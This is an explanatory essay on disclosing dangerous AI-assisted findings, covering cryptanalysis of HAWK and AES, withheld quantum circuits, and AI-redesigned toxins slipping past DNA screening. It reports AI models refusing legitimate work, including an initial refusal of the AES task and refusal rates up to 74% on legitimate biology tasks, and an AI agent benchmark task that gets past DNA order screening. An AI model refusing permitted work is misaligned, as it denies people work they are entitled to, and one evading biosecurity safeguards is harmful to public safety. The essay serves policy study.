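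The researchers carried out a complete attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for codebreakers and never proposed for use. They recovered the secret keys for two public keys, each within a few hours on one server. They then signed messages with the recovered keys, and the designers' software accepted the signatures. Anthropic released the code, so others can check the result.

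### How HAWK's designers heard and what they did

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. The designers reviewed the work. Straznickas and Weis write that the designers were especially helpful in crediting earlier research, and that AI assistance makes this crediting harder. On 28 July Anthropic posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list and released the paper at the same time.

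A cryptographer on the list confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), whose company sells cryptographic security assessments. The 17-hour figure is misleading because the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

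HAWK's designers concluded that restoring its security would make it uncompetitive. Its appeal was its short signatures and speed, and repairing it meant roughly doubling its parameters or moving to a more complex structure. One participant in the discussion had pointed out that the largest version of HAWK took up about as much space as ML-DSA-44, a scheme NIST had standardised. So the attack ended the candidacy of a scheme whose advantage was already narrow. No deployed system used HAWK, and Straznickas and Weis found that their attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

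Other researchers were getting close to similar results during the weeks of private notice. In a draft dated 17 July, a researcher on the list disclosed a separate, weaker attack on HAWK, developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and based on a different mathematical approach. Human cryptographers were also publishing on HAWK. Software maintainers report a similar pattern, in which rediscoveries of the same flaw cluster together. These parallel efforts suggest that keeping the attack private for longer would have achieved little.

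### The attack on a weakened AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and researchers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice. It does not work on the full cipher, so neither of Anthropic's two results broke deployed encryption.

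The model at first refused the task, responding that nothing easy was left to find in such a heavily studied cipher. An Anthropic researcher sent it a few short messages telling it to aim higher, and the main idea came three days after the last message. This result also cost about $100,000. Two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the attack was correct, and Anthropic also consulted academics.

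Green considers the AES result much less interesting than the HAWK one. He calls it a modest improvement on work from 2013 and doubts that all of the calculated gain would hold up if someone could work out every detail. Nobody can test this by running the attack, which would take about 2^89 operations. Anthropic published the paper and the model's working notes from the stage when it found the main idea, so specialists can at least follow the argument.

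Anyone can test a HAWK-256 key, but experts have to judge attacks that exist only on paper, and AI can now produce papers describing such attacks faster than experts can read them. According to Qtonic, participants on the NIST list wanted AI-assisted claims to come with computer-checkable proofs or working attacks on small targets.

A claim about HAWK from June shows the danger of publishing untested attacks, and also how AI can help test them. Four researchers published an attack that would have been far more serious than Anthropic's, but said it rested on assumptions they had not tested. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes building much of it in two days with a few hundred prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. One assumption failed, and he published the correction ten days after the original paper. Because the claim was public, an outsider could test it. A similar claim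 against a method in daily use might have caused a rush to replace that method before anyone found the mistake.

### Why Anthropic chose to publish

Anthropic said it released the HAWK attack because the competition exists to find weaknesses before anyone adopts a scheme. This is a strong argument, since a candidate has no users to disrupt if it is dropped, and withholding the attack might have led NIST to standardize a weak scheme. The competition worked this way before AI was used to find attacks. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, with about an hour of computing on an ordinary PC.

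Publication also revealed little about AI's abilities that others could not learn themselves. Anthropic worked with universities on CryptanalysisBench, a public set of 191 codebreaking tasks. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), the five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks. One of the five was GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. The tests also revealed a flaw in the SpoC cipher design and an error in the security proof of another scheme, KINDI, which the researchers believe nobody had noticed. Bruce Schneier, the security writer who runs the site, described the results as early.

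Anthropic did hold back some later work. It reported that Mythos Preview could recover a key from a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages, while the best earlier one needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The full cipher has 24 rounds, so the attack does not endanger users, and Anthropic said it was delaying the details to study the attack further. Other researchers already know that a practical attack on the 13-round version exists and roughly how much time and data it needs.

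### Google's proof without the method

Four months earlier, Google had deliberately disclosed only part of a result about quantum computers. On 31 March 2026 it published an estimate that a quantum computer would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of such a machine) and a few minutes to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. No machine of that size exists. Google consulted the US government before publishing, and it withheld the circuits, the detailed lists of operations that the machine would carry out. Ivezic (2026), in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, and EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization* describe the disclosure, and neither credits AI with Google's result.

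Google kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A program tests a circuit and counts the resources it uses, and the proof is meant to show that this program accepted a circuit with the figures Google gave. Google urged other teams to do the same.

In April the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to forge a proof. The forged proof described a circuit with fewer qubits than Google's and no Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive operations that such circuits need. Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, says nobody doubted Google's science. But readers who cannot see the circuit have to rely on the proof, and cannot check the argument themselves as they could in an ordinary paper.

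Oratomic, a quantum computing start-up, published its own estimate on the same day, of roughly 10,000 to 26,000 qubits in a different type of machine. It released its full estimates and defended the decision in a statement, arguing that withholding them would slow the whole field, while credible numbers would give researchers, companies and governments a common reference. EtherWorld attributes the result to engineering improvements and does not mention AI in its account.

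### How the secret came out

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, reconstructed Google's circuits in 63 days. His version matched Google's qubit counts, used about 10% fewer Toffoli gates, and came with open code. Craig Gidney, who had designed the originals at Google, confirmed the match on his blog the same day and concluded, "We should just publish openly." He thought Google had given away too much by announcing that a solution existed, stating exact figures that others could aim for, and leaving clues in its earlier papers.

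Neither account gives any sign that Schrottenloher used AI. AI was used afterwards, in a public contest called ecdsa.fail to improve the circuits further. The contest uses the checking program that Google wrote for its proof, which was designed to keep its method secret. The program scores any proposed circuit automatically, which suits an AI search, and EtherWorld reports that amateurs used AI systems to look for improvements. By early June the contest had beaten Google's circuit by 8.4% on a combined measure of size and number of operations, so Google's program helped people without special training improve on its method.

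EtherWorld also relays a claim by Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, that Gidney had found the main improvement about a year earlier and had not published it because of pressure to keep it quiet. If Drake is right, the idea stayed secret for about a year while nobody knew it existed, but for only two months after Google announced it. This is one secondhand case, but it supports Gidney's view that the announcement itself was the most useful clue.

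The 63 days of secrecy protected nobody, because no attacker had a machine that could run the circuits. Secrecy could have helped only if it had lasted until such machines existed, perhaps years later. The figures Google published were more useful because they gave organisations a reason to replace elliptic-curve methods sooner. Withholding the circuits did little harm to defenders, but it made the figures harder to check and did not keep the circuits secret for long.

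### Whether strong results will stay secret

Ivezic expects governments and company lawyers to draw a different lesson from the Google episode than Gidney does, namely that publishing even part of a result helps others work out the rest. He therefore predicts that laboratories will increasingly stay silent. He has heard rumours that some already do, but says he cannot verify them. He himself thinks openness is the better policy, because defenders everywhere use the published papers to decide when to replace their encryption.

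His precedents are real but mixed. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, at the British signals agency GCHQ, worked out the public-key method now called RSA. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three academics had published the same method by 1977, so secrecy delayed credit to Cocks far longer than it delayed public knowledge of the method. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher DES discovered a general way of attacking ciphers. They strengthened DES against it and kept the technique secret at the request of the National Security Agency, the American signals agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in the late 1980s. Until then, DES users were protected, but designers of other ciphers didn't know they needed to guard against the attack.

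According to a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, if a laboratory's AI found a general way to break public-key encryption, the government might swear the company to secrecy and the public might never know. Agencies have obvious reasons to want this, and they already keep some software flaws secret for their own use. But keeping this secret would be harder than it was for GCHQ. Several companies have models that can do this work, and in the HAWK episode two unrelated teams produced AI-assisted attacks within weeks. An agency can bind one laboratory in its own country to secrecy much more easily than it can bind everyone who might ask a similar model the same question.

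Saarinen objects to secrecy for a different reason. He wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, and compares the limits American companies place on their own models with the US government's attempts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography. If only a few companies and agencies have the best tools, independent researchers will find it harder to check whether a method is safe.

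Green thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because governments and companies are moving from older public-key methods to new ones that should resist quantum computers. Weak methods can be broken before the world depends on them, and people can have more trust in those that survive. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the underlying mathematical problems at once.

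### Candidates, standards and methods in use

Green's argument is convincing for a candidate such as HAWK, but it weakens with every product that adopts a new method. It is therefore a good reason to use AI to look for attacks on new methods now, while they are still easy to replace. The expectation of secrecy applies mainly to widely used methods, where agencies would gain most from staying quiet. Anthropic's publication of the HAWK attack is poor evidence against that expectation, since no agency would have gained from keeping the attack secret.

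McEliece, an encryption scheme nearly 50 years old, falls between the two. An international standard adopted a version of it in 2026. In August, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack, and AI Frontiers reports that, by their preliminary estimates, finding a key would take less computation than NIST's security thresholds require. Saarinen, who is much more cautious, explains that the main result is a way to tell a public key from random data, which does not by itself let anyone read messages. The researchers could not run a complete attack even on a small version, and he had found no convincing evidence either way. Yet he thought people were already acting as if McEliece were broken. Publishing the paper openly let specialists examine the claim, but it also damaged trust in the standard before anyone knew whether the claim was true.

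Solving a public challenge can show that an attack works without describing it, and is simpler than Google's proof. Ivezic suggests that anyone claiming a break should do this, for example by producing a valid signature for a key they were never given. Saarinen did something similar for a separate attack he found with AI's help, recovering the secret keys for five McEliece challenge problems with unusual settings and posting them for others to check. Such demonstrations would also expose fraudsters who use secrecy to hide false claims, a problem Ivezic expects to grow. But they work only for attacks that someone can run, and they still reveal that a solution exists.

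For an encryption method in daily use, the least harmful course may be to tell people to stop using it and give few reasons. The National Security Agency did this in 2015 when it turned away from elliptic curves years before replacements were ready. Organisations could then start switching, while attackers would get neither the attack nor exact figures to aim for. The finder might need to keep the attack secret long after the switch, until old recordings of encrypted messages no longer mattered. But many organisations would hesitate to spend heavily on a warning without evidence, and experts would need to see the attack to provide that evidence.

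Early notice would also be harder to arrange for a widely used method than it was for HAWK. Giving the US government an advance copy did no harm because nobody used the scheme. If a method protected messages worldwide, an advance copy would let one government read other countries' traffic before they could switch. The finder could reduce that advantage by telling standards bodies and experts in several countries at the same time, but that would increase the risk of leaks.

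Anthropic's disclosure policy offers little guidance on attacks on encryption beyond agreeing a timetable with vendors. In its July announcement, the company asked what researchers should do if a model breaks a system in use, and said that academia, government and industry would all have to help answer the question. CyberScoop's *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* reported that the question was unresolved.

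## How biological and chemical findings are restricted

Scientists who find something dangerous in biology or chemistry usually leave the details out of the paper, as Urbina and Ekins did with their 40,000 molecules. Other scientists then cannot check the work or use it to build a defence. Microsoft's Paraphrase Project tried a more elaborate arrangement between 2023 and 2025. After finding that AI-redesigned proteins could evade DNA synthesis screening, the researchers privately warned the affected companies and helped them fix their software. They also set up a way for vetted scientists to apply for the material omitted from the published paper.

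### The private warning

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that screening software would no longer recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. The redesign would change the toxin's sequence but keep its function, and most screening software checks only the sequence.

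Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, tried the idea on a computer while preparing a case study for an October 2023 workshop at the University of Washington. They then asked DNA companies to screen the redesigned sequences. Microsoft names two companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and says the researchers dealt directly with their chief executives and chief scientists. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that there were four companies and that nearly all the sequences passed screening.

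At the workshop, the researchers met Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council. The Tech reports that he was holding their paper and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. They kept the work confidential and had to decide whom to tell.

Jake Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, helped decide whom to include. The group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to qualify. This rule for admission applies Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession. It also suggests that the secret was fragile, because skilled outsiders could have repeated the experiment just as quickly.

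The group took the rest of its procedure from software security. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff about handling zero-days, and the team modelled its response on the emergency teams that coordinate repairs after computer security incidents. The twelve people who signed the paper came from eight organisations, including makers of DNA and screening software. Most people who knew about the vulnerability were therefore helping to fix it and had a reason to keep quiet until the work was finished.

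### The repair and the gaps that remained

The joint work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The researchers generated redesigned sequences, ran them through the screening programs and scored the results, and the programs' developers then updated their software. The set of sequences eventually contained more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's public radio report *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

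Published accounts of the improvement are hard to compare. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) says that four developers' programs at first left hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences unflagged and that each missed only a few percent after the repair. But a few hundred out of 75,000 is less than 1%, which is lower than the rate after the repair, so the "hundreds" must refer to a smaller group of sequences. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives the worst figure in its title. Before the repair, some programs seem to have missed almost everything in at least one test, and afterwards they missed a few sequences in every hundred.

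A few percent is a large improvement, but an attacker needs only one working sequence to pass screening. Microsoft says that companies around the world have adopted the repairs, while eWeek reports only that most screening providers issued upgrades. Better software also does not help with the DNA sellers that, according to eWeek, do not screen orders at all.

In July 2026 much the same team published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on whether the repaired programs still work when a customer orders a redesigned gene in pieces. Two of the four programs worked without further changes, even with pieces shorter than US guidance then required them to recognise. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions did better. The researchers concluded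 that the programs would probably still flag an order from a determined adversary who both redesigned and divided a sequence.

The follow-up shows little about the few percent of sequences that got through the original repair, because it used only sequences that at least three of the four programs had already caught when whole. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that develop screening software. They know the programs better than an outsider would, but a test by people with no stake in the result would be more persuasive.

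Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, because it checks whether sequences resemble known threats. The lasting remedy would be software that predicts what a sequence does. Early versions exist, but the team says none is ready for use, and nobody knows whether such prediction is possible for very short sequences. A company might instead have to consider who the customer is and what else they have ordered.

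### What nobody tested in a laboratory

The researchers used software to predict whether each redesigned protein would fold into roughly the same shape as the original, a clue to whether it would still be toxic. They made none of the proteins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory work would be an important check on the threat, but difficult because treaties against developing biological weapons might forbid it.

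The detection rates therefore apply to designs that looked likely to work. If most of those designs would have failed in a living cell, the original gap was less serious than the rates make it seem.

A separate study tested the idea safely by redesigning harmless proteins and making them in a laboratory. Wittmann and colleagues report that its evidence suggests the tested design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to escape the repaired software while keeping it functional. This is reassuring about screening since the repair but less informative about the original gap, because smaller changes might have evaded the old software.

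Nobody knows how dangerous the withheld sequences are, and the most direct way to find out would be to make them. Given this uncertainty, restricting them is reasonable, because each sequence is of little use to most readers and a few might be harmful.

### Who may see the withheld material

The team sorted its data and code into several tiers by potential hazard, with low-risk summaries in the lowest, sensitive technical data in the middle, and critical software in the highest. AIChE gives the AI-generated sequences for potential toxins as an example of the more sensitive material. Under this system, someone who only needs to check a statistic doesn't have to receive the means of producing new designs.

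A scientist who wants restricted material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Applicants state who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Before receiving the material, successful applicants must sign a usage agreement written for their case, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

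The material can also be declassified when the risk subsides, and if IBBIS closes, responsibility passes to another trusted organisation. Microsoft says the project gave IBBIS a permanent endowment to pay for storage, distribution and running the scheme. It modelled the endowment on a Stanford University study of AI that is funded to last as long as the university does. IBBIS therefore doesn't need to charge applicants or win a new grant each year.

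IBBIS is less detached than AIChE suggests by calling it a neutral third party. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper, and the project that produced the withheld findings also funds their protection. Her knowledge of the material is useful when judging requests for access. But a researcher who wants to show that the team exaggerated the danger must apply to an organisation that helped write the paper.

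Asking for an affiliation makes vetting easier, but it probably favours people at well-known universities and companies over independent researchers and those at little-known institutions. Successful applicants, who must promise secrecy, can check the results and report whether they hold, but they can't publish the evidence, so readers have to trust them as well as the original researchers. Once IBBIS has sent out a file, an agreement may deter recipients from sharing it but can't bring back the copies.

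The scheme gives little protection against experts, who could generate similar sequences themselves. It mainly keeps finished designs from people who could use them but not produce them, the group in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. As design tools become easier to use, that group will shrink and withholding the files will matter less. This could justify declassifying them even if the underlying danger had grown, but the condition "when the risk subsides" does not clearly cover that case.

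The 2026 follow-up used the same scheme for its supporting data. It also identified the screening companies only as Provider 1 to Provider 4, so neither an attacker nor a DNA company choosing a program to buy can tell from the article which one is weakest. The researchers warn that a program good at catching traditional threats may be worse at catching highly engineered ones, which makes the company's choice harder.

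### The journal's part and the critics

*Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025 and accepted the access scheme as part of it. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. The scheme let the paper omit key details, as the US advisory board first wanted for the H5N1 papers, while still giving other scientists a way to obtain them.

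Microsoft describes the project as confidential throughout the two years between the discovery and the *Science* paper, but the outline became public sooner. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint that the Paraphrase team posted in December 2024, about 14 months after the workshop. The preprint's title refers to making DNA screening "AI-resilient". So the full delay came partly from repairing the software and partly from publishing in a journal and agreeing on what to withhold.

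Fourteen months is much longer than the 90 days software companies traditionally received, but the two cases differ. Attackers can study a software patch in private, while an outsider who wants to probe a DNA company's screening usually has to place orders, which leave a record. Attackers also appear to be rarer. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told WBHM that his company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people really attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". He is a co-author of the paper and chairs the suppliers' association, and his count covers only the orders Twist noticed.

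Before publication, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that the work could be reproduced, while others wanted as little published as possible. The tiers were a compromise.

After publication, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, objected to the project's priorities. According to eWeek, he thinks too much attention to software flaws risks overlooking a larger threat, the possibility of clandestine biological weapons. A government with its own laboratories does not need to buy DNA from a company that screens orders, so repairing the screening software would do little to stop it. Endy's point is a good reason not to treat repaired software as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to leave it unrepaired, since screening is aimed at less capable attackers.

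Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants safeguards built into the protein design tools themselves. Casadevall approved of the repair but asked which weaknesses remain unknown. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, also praised the work but wondered how anyone could get ahead of a technology moving this fast. In these comments, all three addressed how much a single repair can achieve, and none argued against restricting the sequences.

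Microsoft hopes other fields will copy the scheme, but the cost may prevent this. A large company can afford a permanent endowment and an expert committee for one famous result. A university laboratory with a worrying dataset would need an organisation such as IBBIS to manage it at low cost alongside many other datasets.

### Tests that are only partly public

Most researchers face the same decision about what to withhold or share, on a smaller scale. In 2026, several groups published tests of what AI models can do in biology, and a detailed test of a dangerous ability partly describes how to use it.

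Two of the three tasks in ABC-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, are fairly routine. The third asks the agent to get past the screening of DNA orders, and Liu and colleagues left its prompt out of their paper. They acknowledged that publishing such tests creates an attention hazard, but judged the benefit greater because AI companies already use the benchmark before releasing models. Those companies have the full test, so the omission affects only other readers.

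One reason the researchers gave was that the benchmark tests abilities already documented in the public literature. That does not fit the task that worried them most, the screening task, which the paper says has no published protocol and requires a creative solution. The best model scored 0.78 on it, against an average of 0.22 for 13 human experts, though having to solve it by writing code may have lowered the experts' scores. Removing the prompt does not hide the fact that an AI system can do this, and the results also show which models refused.

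*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 107 tasks, only two of which are public. In 46 tasks, an ordinary-looking request conceals a hazard, and a model should refuse. The other 61 are legitimate analyses adapted from published research, which models should usually help with. Wintermute and colleagues say that restricting the full set follows accepted practice in biosecurity, but their data statement names no outside body to judge requests for access.

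Biosecurity is a good reason to restrict the 46 tasks with hidden hazards, because together they show ways to disguise a hazard. It is a weaker reason to restrict the other 61, because the underlying work is already in journals. A separate reason to keep those 61 private is that a model may score well by remembering the answers if the test leaks into its training data. A research group that withholds a test should say which reason applies, because a test withheld only to prevent leaks can still be shown to outsiders who agree not to post it online.

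In *BioTIER*, a set of 542 questions, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sort biological topics into three groups by who should get answers. They want models to refuse general users' questions about a very narrow group of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Under their scheme, models could answer questions about the second group for verified scientists, and should always answer those in the third, which covers ordinary biology and harmless questions about risky subjects.

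A study of 52 models found that most of them always answered questions on one theme in the most dangerous group. The published paper identifies that theme by a code instead of a name. Governments can still see that the gap exists, and developers can use the benchmark to find it in their own models. An attacker learns only that some dangerous subject is poorly guarded, which is little help because the least guarded model in the study answered 95% of the questions it should have refused.

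### Informed openness

The fullest defence of publishing is in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much AI helps beginners. The researchers gave some people with little biology experience access to several AI models and limited others to the internet. Average accuracy was about 5% for the internet group and over 17% for the AI group. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was a little over three times as high. The beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

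All the tasks took place on a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, compare the result with a trial of 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve beginners' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about finding and using information than about making anything.

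They recognised that the finding could be an attention hazard, because it tells people without training that AI can replace some of the expertise they lack. They published it anyway under what they call the principle of informed openness, citing the advisory board that had considered the H5N1 papers. They take this to mean telling the public enough about a risk for governments and companies to respond, while leaving out anything that could serve as instructions. They reported combined results and omitted operational detail. They argued that concealing the result would have hidden a fast-changing danger from the people who need to set rules for it.

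The argument is convincing in this case for two reasons. The paper lost little by omitting the dangerous details, because its general result made sense without them. The models were also already available, so a would-be attacker could learn what they do by trying one, while policymakers were less likely to run a controlled trial of their own.

Informed openness is less helpful for ABC-Bench. The worrying finding is that an AI agent can get past a safeguard, and a paper about that finding cannot leave it out. Liu and colleagues could have told AI developers and DNA companies privately and published later, as the Paraphrase team did. The principle allows either immediate or delayed publication, because it mainly concerns what to include in a paper rather than when to publish it.

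Informed openness also doesn't establish who should draw the line between a result and an instruction. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues judged their own work, which scientists have an interest in publishing. The Paraphrase team consulted outsiders and got conflicting advice. Omitting a method may not protect it for long, as Google found with its circuits. Informed openness is a useful rule for writing up a finding once there are good reasons to publish it, but it doesn't provide those reasons.

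### Limits on the data that models learn from

Developers can also control what an AI model learns, before it produces any finding. Chan and colleagues recommend that developers check where their training data come from, sort the data by risk, and leave out selected material such as the sequences of restricted pathogens. Marshall and colleagues divide topics into three groups and want the most dangerous group removed from training data.

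Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA from all domains of life, but its developers excluded the sequences of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later trained the model further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues conclude that leaving data out is not enough. They also describe tests in which a protein model could often reconstruct known hazardous proteins even though its developers had removed sensitive sequences.

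Excluding data is still attractive for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. Such models are common in biology. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI tools for biology that examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The survey found no link between how open a tool was and how useful it would be for misuse, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier tools.

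Restricting the data at their source would make them harder to put back. A database could use managed access, as is done with the Paraphrase files, and release sensitive records only to approved scientists. Some uses don't require releasing the data. For example, the screening system SecureDNA checks a customer's order against a confidential list of hazards without revealing the list to the customer or the order to the people who keep the list.

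The main objection to restricting these data is that they also protect people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how well virus variants would spread and escape immunity, and to speed the development of vaccines and treatments. A model that can't identify immune-evading variants is less useful to attackers, but also to vaccine makers deciding which variants to prepare for. Restrictions could also hinder surveillance, which depends on laboratories in many countries sharing sequences quickly. If a committee takes weeks to approve a request, the delay might do little harm to a study of old toxins but a great deal during an outbreak.

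None of these studies measured how much data limits would slow such work. The nearest evidence concerns models that refuse questions, and it shows that crude restrictions also block legitimate requests. Wintermute and colleagues found that AI systems refused between 7% and 74% of legitimate tasks, depending on the system, and that most refused legitimate tasks more often than tasks with a hidden hazard. Most refusals came from filters that seemed to react to alarming words rather than to the biology. Marshall and colleagues found a better balance in some models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of dangerous questions at first and 73.5% when retested a few weeks later, while answering almost as many harmless ones as before.

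Leaving data out of a model's training is a blunter restriction than making the model refuse requests. A company can switch off a filter for a vetted vaccine researcher, but a model that never learned about human viruses can't help anyone with them. For the most dual-use abilities, Liu and colleagues favour keeping two versions of a model. The widely available one would lack the dangerous ability, and accredited researchers would use a fuller one after an identity check.

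Which data are restricted matters as much as who may use them. Sequences of a virus already circulating are of little help to an attacker, who could get them from a patient, and surveillance needs them immediately. Experimental results showing which changes would help a virus spread more easily between people are more dangerous, and far fewer scientists need them. Restricting only these results would fit Pannu and colleagues' focus on pandemics and leave most vaccine work unaffected, though a vaccine designer preparing for a virus's next change might still have to apply for access.

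## Decisions by developers, journals and review committees

When a company's own AI model finds something dangerous, the company usually decides first what to do about it, because nobody else knows yet. Anthropic chose whom to tell about the flaws that Mythos Preview found, when to publish the attack on HAWK and how much to hold back about LEA. Nobody appointed it to make these choices. A customer who runs the model is in the same position, as Glasswing's partners were with flaws in their own products.

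### What companies know and what they stand to gain

A developer can tell better than any outsider whether its model could repeat a finding, because it has records of the model's failures as well as its successes. It can also act quickly. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, which is little time for a public consultation. The developer also controls access to the model. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company generally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees them breaking its policies. A journal has no such power over people who have already read a paper, though a partner that loses access to the model still has whatever it found.

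Publicity is one reason the same company may decide badly, since announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises it. In an article for ProMarket, Madhavi Singh repeats some critics' view that the alarm over Mythos was a marketing gimmick, and recalls that the large-scale harms predicted for GPT-2 did not appear after its release. The comparison is only partly fair, because outside firms have since confirmed thousands of the flaws that Claude found, although Anthropic chose which results the public saw first.

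Customer relationships are another possible source of favouritism. Once Glasswing's free credits run out, members pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview. They can buy access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three are launch partners, and Amazon and Google are also large investors in Anthropic. A neutral body would probably have picked these three as well, because so many people depend on their software. Favouritism would be easier to hide in less obvious choices, such as which security vendors or open-source projects got in.

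Commercial and safety reasons can also favour the same decision. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who receives only a finished patch poses much less risk than one who can question the model directly. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside its own scanning product for business customers and began building it into partners' products. The security reasoning is sound, but it also favours selling products over opening the model to independent researchers.

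O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) warn in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that vague legal definitions could lead companies to report too much to government, to avoid liability for staying silent, or too little, if they fear that the law will not protect what they report. Competition encourages silence more consistently, because rivals can use a full account of a finding to get the same result. A company that withholds a method to keep its lead can say it did so for safety, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that is true.

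### The dispute over Glasswing's members

Anthropic's choice of who to include in Glasswing drew public debate. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie accepted that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly, and that it made sense for the largest vendors to patch first. But they objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, when its mistakes would harm people "who never had a say".

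Schneier and Lie also doubted that fifty companies could check a wide enough range of software. Models like Mythos do best on software that resembles their training data, such as web browsers and the Linux kernel, and are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. A specialist in one of those fields could make up for the weakness, but so could an attacker with the same expertise. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, independent audits, and compulsory publication of overall performance figures.

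Later data support their demand for figures. In April Anthropic reported that its contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but did not say how often the model raised false alarms. In Anthropic's larger review, published in May, agreement on high and critical ratings was only 62%. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but anyone who relied on the first would have overestimated how well the model judged severity.

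Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre called the limited release "responsible" within a week, according to disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). A former official of the US Federal Trade Commission disagreed in *Fortune* (2026), recalling that the commission used to require reasonable security measures from technology companies instead of waiting for them to assess the risks at their own discretion.

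Those left out of the first group had more practical complaints. One was Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of products. According to the blog of the vendor Liverton Security, he observed that the group omitted many critical projects the internet depends on. *Policy Pulse* warned companies whose software depends on a partner's products to expect waves of patches at times they could not control.

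Singh sees two possible breaches of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which forbids agreements between firms that restrain trade. Members exchange technical information in private, which could lead them to behave alike in the market. They can also secure their products before their rivals can, so Google can harden its browser while competing browsers wait, and CrowdStrike gains an advantage over smaller security firms. The published list did not include OpenAI, Meta or Oracle, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided what counted as critical.

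Her argument about exclusion depends on who did the excluding. A supplier that picks its own customers is in a much stronger legal position than a group of competitors who agree to shut others out, and by Anthropic's account, it chose the members itself. Her argument would be stronger if partners had helped choose later members. Her concern about shared information applies whoever chose them, though exchanges limited to security flaws are easier to defend than exchanges about products or prices.

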